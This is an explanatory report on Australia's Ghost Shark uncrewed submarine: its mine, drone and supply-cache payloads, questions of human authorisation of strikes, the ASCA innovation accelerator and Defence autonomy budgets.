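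Nobody outside the program knows how many production vehicles the navy has now. In October 2026 Conroy said that Ghost Sharks were reaching the navy "at an increasing rate", according to the ministerial release reproduced in *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (Luck, 2026). An even pace over the five-year contract would put the total at about five to ten by the end of the year, but the factory may well have delivered fewer because its output is still increasing.

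The vehicles go to the Maritime Autonomous Systems Unit, which the navy formally named in April 2026. The unit also operates Bluebottle, an uncrewed surface vessel, and Speartooth, a smaller underwater vehicle. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) says the unit has a control centre and a team that can deploy vehicles from any wharf in the world. The unit also handles training, testing and working out how to use the vehicles.

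### Mines, drones and supply caches

For years officials described Ghost Shark's military role only in general terms. On 19 October 2026, at Anduril's Sydney factory, Conroy revealed three payloads: sea mines, aerial drones and supply caches.

Ghost Shark can carry 12 of the mines on display, according to the official transcript cited by Ghost Fleet Journal. It could lay them in a strait or outside a harbour. The drones belong to Anduril's ALTIUS family and can conduct surveillance or attack targets. *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads* (Arthur, 2026) identifies them as ALTIUS-600 loitering munitions, which can circle an area before diving onto a target. The caches would let the vehicle leave equipment for others to collect. *Ghost Shark Extra-Large Uncrewed Underwater Vehicles' Payload Bay Seen For First Time* (Newdick, 2026) describes this as seabed resupply,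 and *Australia Expands Ghost Shark Submarine's Role to Include Sea Mines* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that special forces are among the intended users.

The best public evidence is for the drones. The video shows Ghost Shark using a 12-tube launcher, and *Der Ghost Shark hat jetzt Zähne* (Linnemann, 2026) describes it extending the launcher and firing ALTIUS drones during a test at sea. This demonstrates a difficult step, since the launcher has to work after being carried under water. It does not show that a drone launched this way can find a target, stay in contact with an operator or hit anything.

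The evidence for the mines and caches is weaker. Officials displayed the equipment and described what it would do, but the published accounts report no mine-laying trial or recovery of a cache from the seabed. The ministerial release refers to the "development and integration" of payloads, and *New payloads take Australian navy to next milestone in uncrewed system development* (Cazalet, 2026) calls them planned options.

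Some of the payloads were due to take part in Maritime Big Play Pacific, an exercise off San Diego from 5 to 25 October. Maritime Big Play is a series of trials under AUKUS Pillar II, the part of the Australia–UK–US security pact that covers shared advanced technology. Conroy said in 2025 that a Ghost Shark worked with British and American equipment in the previous exercise. The US Navy announced that the 2026 exercise would include live-fire scenarios. The Australian release did not list the payloads that would take part, so the exercise is not evidence that Ghost Shark laid a mine or carried out a strike.

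The three countries are also developing payloads together. In May 2026 their defence ministers chose payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles as the first "signature project" of Pillar II. If the countries agree on common fittings and software, the Australian navy could use a British or American payload without paying the full cost of developing it.

### Who gives the order?

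A drone strike gives a person some opportunity to approve the attack. Ghost Shark has to come to or near the surface to launch the drone, and there it can raise a mast and send a picture to its control centre. After launch, an operator could direct the drone by radio if either the drone or Ghost Shark has a working link. An enemy would try to jam that link, and a long exchange at the surface would make Ghost Shark easier to find.

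Mine-laying is harder to supervise because the vehicle can do all of it under water. Before the vehicle departs, a commander would probably have to approve the minefield's position, the period in which the vehicle may lay it and the conditions for turning back. The commander could instead require the vehicle to keep its mines on board unless it receives a final order by radio. That is safer if a ceasefire begins during the voyage, but jamming could then stop the operation.

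Once laid, a modern mine can detect the sound, magnetism or pressure of a passing ship and explode only if the signal matches preset conditions. Approving the minefield is therefore different from approving an attack on a particular ship, which may pass days later when Ghost Shark is far away.

Officials have said little about how Australia would handle any of this. When the navy announced its new unit, it described strike missions but did not say who may authorise them. When a reporter asked at the contract announcement whether Ghost Shark could detect or attack enemy submarines, Marles said he would be "a little coy", according to the Australian Department of Defence's transcript. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who knew when a vehicle had to radio for permission would know when to look for it. But the government could say whether a person must approve every drone strike, or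 at what level an officer may order mines to be laid, without revealing a route or a radio schedule.

### The American comparison

The US Navy's Orca project has moved more slowly. In February 2019 the Navy gave Boeing a US$274 million contract for what became five vehicles, with the first due in December 2020. In September 2022 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that Orca was at least three years late and that its estimated cost had risen by 64%, to about US$621 million. Boeing delivered the first test vehicle in December 2023, almost five years after the contract, whereas Anduril needed about two years for its first Ghost Shark prototype. Orca is much larger, at about 26 metres long with its payload section, and uses a diesel generator to recharge its batteries. The comparison is good evidence that Australia ran a faster development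 program, but not that Ghost Shark can do what Orca was meant to do.

### Secrecy, proof and ownership

Marles calls Ghost Shark the best vehicle of its kind in the world. Outsiders cannot check this because Defence has published no measured range, noise level, failure rate or time at sea. At the contract announcement, a reporter mentioned past problems with stealth, speed and range and asked whether Marles was satisfied that they had been fixed. He answered "Yes" and did not elaborate. Journalists were also asked not to disclose the factory's location, according to Shephard's *Anduril Australia shows first Ghost Shark for RAN at factory opening*.

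The government replies that the vehicle depends on stealth and that publishing exact numbers would help adversaries. It also points to the prototypes, which arrived early and on budget. In April 2024 Conroy said the first was exceeding its performance targets. This is better evidence than a display model, but Defence chose the targets and has not published them, and a prototype delivered on schedule may still be unreliable on a long voyage.

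Ghost Fleet Journal, an anonymously written newsletter, argues that the number of vehicles is also a poor measure of what the navy can do. Each payload needs its own trained people, maintenance and testing. A navy with plenty of vehicles but only a few qualified mine teams could lay few minefields. The newsletter suggests watching for repeated missions and how quickly crews can prepare a vehicle for the next one. The public would learn more from this evidence than from another payload launch, and Defence could release some of it without revealing where the vehicles go.

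Critics can also question the government's description of Ghost Shark as "truly sovereign". Anduril Australia is a wholly owned subsidiary of the American company Anduril Industries (TWZ, *This Is Australia's Testbed For Its Upcoming 'Ghost Shark' Unmanned Combat Submarines*). The vehicle uses the American company's Lattice software and shares a design with its commercial product. Conroy answers that Australians designed, developed and built Ghost Shark in Australia, with more than 40 local companies supplying parts (Conroy (2025), in *Anduril Sydney Production Facility Opening*).

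That would let Australia build and repair vehicles during a war without waiting for shipments from overseas. But it does not settle who controls the design or who may change the software, and the contract announcement does not say what rights the Commonwealth holds over either. Those rights would matter if the navy wanted to add another company's payload or if Anduril stopped supporting the vehicle.

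Exports raise a similar problem. Conroy says any sale must serve Australia's national interest, and Anduril needs the government's approval. A sale could also need US approval if the vehicle contains American technology covered by US export controls. AUKUS has removed many licence requirements for trade between the three partners, but a sale to a country outside the pact, such as Japan, could still require American permission.

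## ASCA and the ten-year budget for autonomy

Before 2023, Australia ran two main programs for military innovation, the Defence Innovation Hub and the Next Generation Technologies Fund. After seven years they had failed to get their projects into service, according to The Strategist's *Accelerating defence innovation into ADF service* (2023). In April 2023 the Defence Strategic Review, a government-commissioned study of the armed forces, found both programs no longer fit for purpose and recommended a new body, the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator (ASCA).

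ASCA opened on 1 July 2023 with A$3.4 billion for its first ten years, including A$748 million for the first four. Defence Connect's *ASCA opens for business* reports that ASCA also had 18 months to test and refine its way of working. ASCA pays companies and universities to develop technology rather than developing it itself. Its missions are meant to deliver equipment to the forces within about three years. Two smaller programs support ideas at earlier stages.

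Professor Emily Hilder led ASCA from the start. In February 2025 Major General Hugh Meggitt, who had run special operations modernisation at the forces' joint headquarters, replaced her. ASCA also moved into the group of the Vice Chief of the Defence Force, the second most senior officer. The government's reason, according to EX2's *ASCA gets new chief and is moved into VCDF Group*, was to tie ASCA's spending more closely to what the forces need on operations.

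The budget table in the Department of Defence's *2026 Integrated Investment Program* (2026), or IIP, gives ASCA A$3.8 billion to A$4.3 billion over ten years, of which the government has approved A$2.8 billion. Ministers usually say that ASCA will now get "up to" A$4.3 billion.

### From problem statement to purchase

Each ASCA mission begins with a question that the Vice Chief approves. One of the first was how Australia could get through and weaken an enemy's air defences so that long-range strikes reach their targets. ASCA (2023) told companies that no mission would start without an "endorsed pathway to acquisition", meaning an agreed way for Defence to buy the result.

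Hilder described this as the main change from earlier programs, in which the services had only endorsed a technology as relevant. Australian Defence Magazine's *Inaugural ASCA mission ATM released* quotes her as saying that ASCA would also have to work out early who would operate the equipment and how Defence would maintain it.

ASCA then advertises for proposals. The first round opened in November 2023. Chosen companies were to refine their ideas with Defence by May 2024, and the successful ones would have up to three years to deliver. A program leader on a fixed term runs each mission. ASCA can stop a mission if the technology proves unworkable or too expensive, or if Defence's needs change.

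The air-defence question became Mission Black Thorn, the first to go through the whole process. ASCA launched it in January 2025, almost 14 months after advertising the question. That was slow for an accelerator, although ASCA was still in its 18-month trial period for most of that time. In 2025, ASCA put more than A$61.5 million into 12-month contracts with two companies for the mission.

The last step is the handover. Meggitt told reporters in April 2026 that ASCA demonstrates the equipment and offers it to a program of record, which decides whether to buy it (Department of Defence, *Press Conference, Melbourne*, 2026). Asked whether Defence would order hundreds or thousands of one new drone, Meggitt said that was up to the program. A company with an endorsed pathway therefore has a likely customer, but Defence hasn't committed to an order.

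### ASCA's part in Ghost Shark and Ghost Bat

Defence and Anduril agreed to develop Ghost Shark in 2022, about a year or more before ASCA existed, so ASCA neither chose the company nor negotiated how to share the costs. ASCA still calls Ghost Shark "Mission Zero", which makes it sound like ASCA's founding project.

ASCA mainly contributed to the move from prototype to production. According to ASCA, the extra A$20.1 million Defence announced in August 2024 was to expand the Australian supply chain and build infrastructure. A year before the government ordered a fleet, an early works deed also provided for Anduril to build a factory. This probably saved time later. ASCA is harder to credit for the speed of development, since the first prototype arrived only nine months after ASCA opened.

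ASCA appears to have had no role in Ghost Bat. Boeing unveiled the aircraft more than four years before ASCA opened, and the air force has its own program of record for it. The IIP's account of ASCA's missions does not mention Ghost Bat, and the aircraft's funding comes from the air operations budget.

### Drones, AI tools and pitch days

ASCA's best-documented mission is Syracuse, which is meant to give the forces Australian-made weapons against small drones. ASCA asked for proposals in May 2025, and 140 companies expressed interest. It signed three contracts, listed in ASCA's *Mission Syracuse*:

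| Company | Announced | Value, excluding sales tax | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM Defence | April 2026 | A$21.3 million | Fractl, a portable laser |
| SYPAQ Systems | April 2026 | A$10.4 million | Corvo Strike, a drone that intercepts other drones |
| Electro Optic Systems | July 2026 | A$5.7 million | R400 Slinger, which combines a machine gun with a laser-guided rocket |

The contracts total A$37.4 million. The IIP had put Syracuse at "over $45 million" in April. Sales tax would only raise the total to about A$41 million, so the IIP figure probably includes other costs or a contract that ASCA hasn't announced yet.

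The weapons are meant partly to make defence cheaper. Conroy said some countries had to use $3 million missiles against $100,000 drones, while the new weapons would cost tens of thousands of dollars. If they work, Australia would buy them through LAND 156, its program of record for counter-drone equipment.

Two other missions concern offensive weapons. Under Talon-Strike, ASCA is paying the Australian company Innovaero A$20.8 million over 18 months to refine and test a loitering munition for the army. Mission Sea-Spear deals with a problem that also affects Ghost Shark. ASCA's *Mission Sea-Spear* describes it as helping the navy certify autonomous vessels to deploy "effects" (a military term that covers weapons) safely and lawfully. ASCA wants a process that the navy can repeat and trace, which could give lawyers better evidence for Article 36 reviews, though it has not named the vessels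 or weapons involved.

ASCA also funds research that is further from use. Its Decision Advantage contracts, worth about A$39.6 million including tax, went to 14 recipients, half of them companies and half universities (one a joint bid). ASCA's listed topics include AI agents, machine reasoning and combining data from different kinds of sensors. Such software might help an officer make sense of conflicting reports from a radar, a satellite and a drone. A smaller competition, the Undersea Navigation Challenge, is for underwater vehicles that cannot use satellite positioning, including Ghost Shark when it dives.

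Pitch days let companies and academics present ideas directly to senior officials, but an invitation does not guarantee a contract. ASCA (2026) invited 15 presenters to the second pitch day of 2026, in Perth on 5 October, to show ways of hiding forces or misleading an enemy. Saab offered wearable camouflage, while Nomis Engineering's "Trojan Caravan" drew on the travel patterns of "grey nomads", the retirees who tour Australia by caravan. ASCA also scheduled a secret-level briefing for companies in November, its second of the year.

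The government set the priorities for this kind of work in its Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy, a ten-year plan launched on 4 August 2026. Australian Defence Magazine's *Defence IS&T Strategy 2026 launched* (2026) lists six: long-range and hypersonic weapons, high-energy lasers, autonomous systems, quantum technology, artificial intelligence and undersea warfare. The IIP had listed the same six in April. Admiral Mark Hammond, by then chief of the defence force, said the strategy would let researchers "fail fast" and get technology to the forces sooner.

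### Whether the work reaches the forces

By April 2026 ASCA had signed more than 125 contracts worth over A$400 million, an average of roughly A$3 million each. That is a lot of activity, but ASCA also has to get equipment into service, which its predecessors failed to do. Ghost Shark has entered service, though it had a large head start. Of the missions ASCA began itself, Talon-Strike may be the closest to service, since it includes certifying the munition for use. The Syracuse contracts were still funding development in July 2026. Missions launched in 2025 have until about 2028 to deliver, so it is too early to call them failures.

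There is little independent evidence about ASCA itself, but the ANAO, Australia's national audit office, has assessed Defence more broadly. Its performance audits featured Defence bodies 21 times in the five years to 2025–26. None of the conclusions was fully positive, six were largely positive, 14 were partly positive and one was adverse. The ANAO also warns that compressed timetables can increase risk, and notes that earlier audits found problems with how Defence handled rapid and unsolicited proposals. ASCA is exposed to these problems because it exists to speed things up, although its small contracts limit the cost of any one mistake.

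Defence replies that ASCA needed time to establish itself and is now delivering. In Australian Defence Magazine's *Third Mission Syracuse contract announced* (2026), Conroy says the mission shows that Defence can "move at speed". Syracuse was faster than Black Thorn, taking about 11 months from the call for proposals to the first contracts. But that is still a long time by the standard of drone technology in Ukraine, which Conroy has said is developing with "incredible rapidity".

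LAND 156 already has funding and began fielding its first equipment in late 2025, so a successful Syracuse weapon would not have to wait for the government to create a new project.

### Adding up the budget

The government has announced several funding totals for autonomy, some of which overlap. The sums below cover the ten years to 2035–36 and come from the IIP, the Department of Defence's summary of it and the release *Albanese Government to invest up to $7 billion in counter drone defence* (2026).

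| Category | Planned sum | How it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed aircraft, including Ghost Bat | A$6.1–8.1 billion | Part of the A$12–15 billion |
| Uncrewed maritime systems | Up to A$4.5 billion | Part of the A$12–15 billion |
| Uncrewed land systems | Up to A$2.4 billion | Part of the A$12–15 billion |
| **All autonomous and uncrewed systems** | **A$12–15 billion** | Sum of the three rows above |
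| Counter-drone systems | Up to A$7 billion | Added to the A$15 billion |
| **Autonomy and counter-drone together** | **Up to A$22 billion** | A$15 billion plus A$7 billion |
| Undersea warfare and uncrewed maritime systems | A$4.8–5.8 billion | Overlaps with the maritime row |
| ASCA | A$3.8–4.3 billion | Separate budget line; any overlap is unclear |

All of this money is part of the A$425 billion plan. The undersea budget line is larger than the maritime one, probably because it also covers a crewed support ship, command systems and ocean data. The undersea figure should not be added to the A$22 billion.

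The IIP's figures for uncrewed aircraft appear inconsistent. Its budget table gives A$6.1 billion to A$8.1 billion, but a feature on Ghost Bat gives "approximately $4.3 billion". The $4.3 billion figure matches the minimum in earlier planning, so the department may have failed to update it.

Much of the money is also still only planned. The government has approved A$1.1 billion of the sum for uncrewed aircraft and A$1.8 billion of the undersea line. The upper estimates are especially uncertain because, across the whole IIP, they total A$560 billion, A$135 billion more than the government has allocated. Defence deliberately plans more projects than it can pay for at once, because some always run late. It therefore cannot spend the upper estimate on everything, and A$12 billion is a safer guide to spending on uncrewed systems than A$15 billion.

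The 2024 plan allocated about A$10 billion to drones and autonomy and A$3 billion to counter-drone systems, according to the Australian Naval Institute's *Learning lessons from Ukraine and Iran*. The new range raises drone and autonomy funding by 20% to 50%, so the 50% increase Conroy cites is right only at the top. The whole investment plan grew by 29%, from A$330 billion to A$425 billion, and now covers a later decade. Autonomy's share of the total was about 3% in 2024 and is now between 2.8% and 3.5%, so it may not have grown. Counter-drone spending has clearly become a higher priority, since its ceiling has more than doubled.

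Open Forum's *Send in the drones* reports that small uncrewed systems get A$2.2 billion to A$3.1 billion. That is about a fifth of the money for autonomy, which gives some support to ASPI's complaint that Australia concentrates on complex machines.

### Speartooth and Bluebottle

The navy's share also pays for two cheaper vehicles that will work alongside Ghost Shark. Speartooth, built by C2 Robotics in Melbourne, is a smaller uncrewed submarine with a shorter range. It can conduct surveillance, carry supplies and attack targets, and its size lets it reach places that Ghost Shark cannot. Defence intends it particularly for work on the seabed, where cables and sensors lie. The April 2026 plan confirmed that the navy would get a fleet of them. C2 Robotics described the four years of development before that as high-risk. Defence says a Speartooth costs less than a Ghost Shark but has not published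 the price or the number it will buy.

Bluebottle is a small surface vessel that runs on sun, wind and waves. The Sydney company Ocius developed it with the navy over ten years. In March 2026 the government ordered 40 more for A$126 million, which will bring the fleet to 55. Conroy said in the Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Canberra* (2026) that Bluebottles stay at sea for 75 days on average and that some have managed more than six months. They patrol at up to six knots, about the pace of a jogger, and can tow a sonar array to listen for submarines. Some already watch the waters off north-western Australia, where they can alert a crewed ship or aircraft to an intruder.

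The order works out at about A$3.2 million per Bluebottle. Ghost Shark's contract average is roughly A$35 million to A$71 million per vehicle, so the navy could buy 11 to 22 Bluebottles for the price of one Ghost Shark. Bluebottles would be much better value for watching a large area of sea in peacetime, but a slow surface vessel is a poor substitute for a submarine that has to approach a defended harbour unseen. The navy is exploring whether Bluebottles could launch drones or carry weapons, which would bring their role closer to Ghost Shark's.
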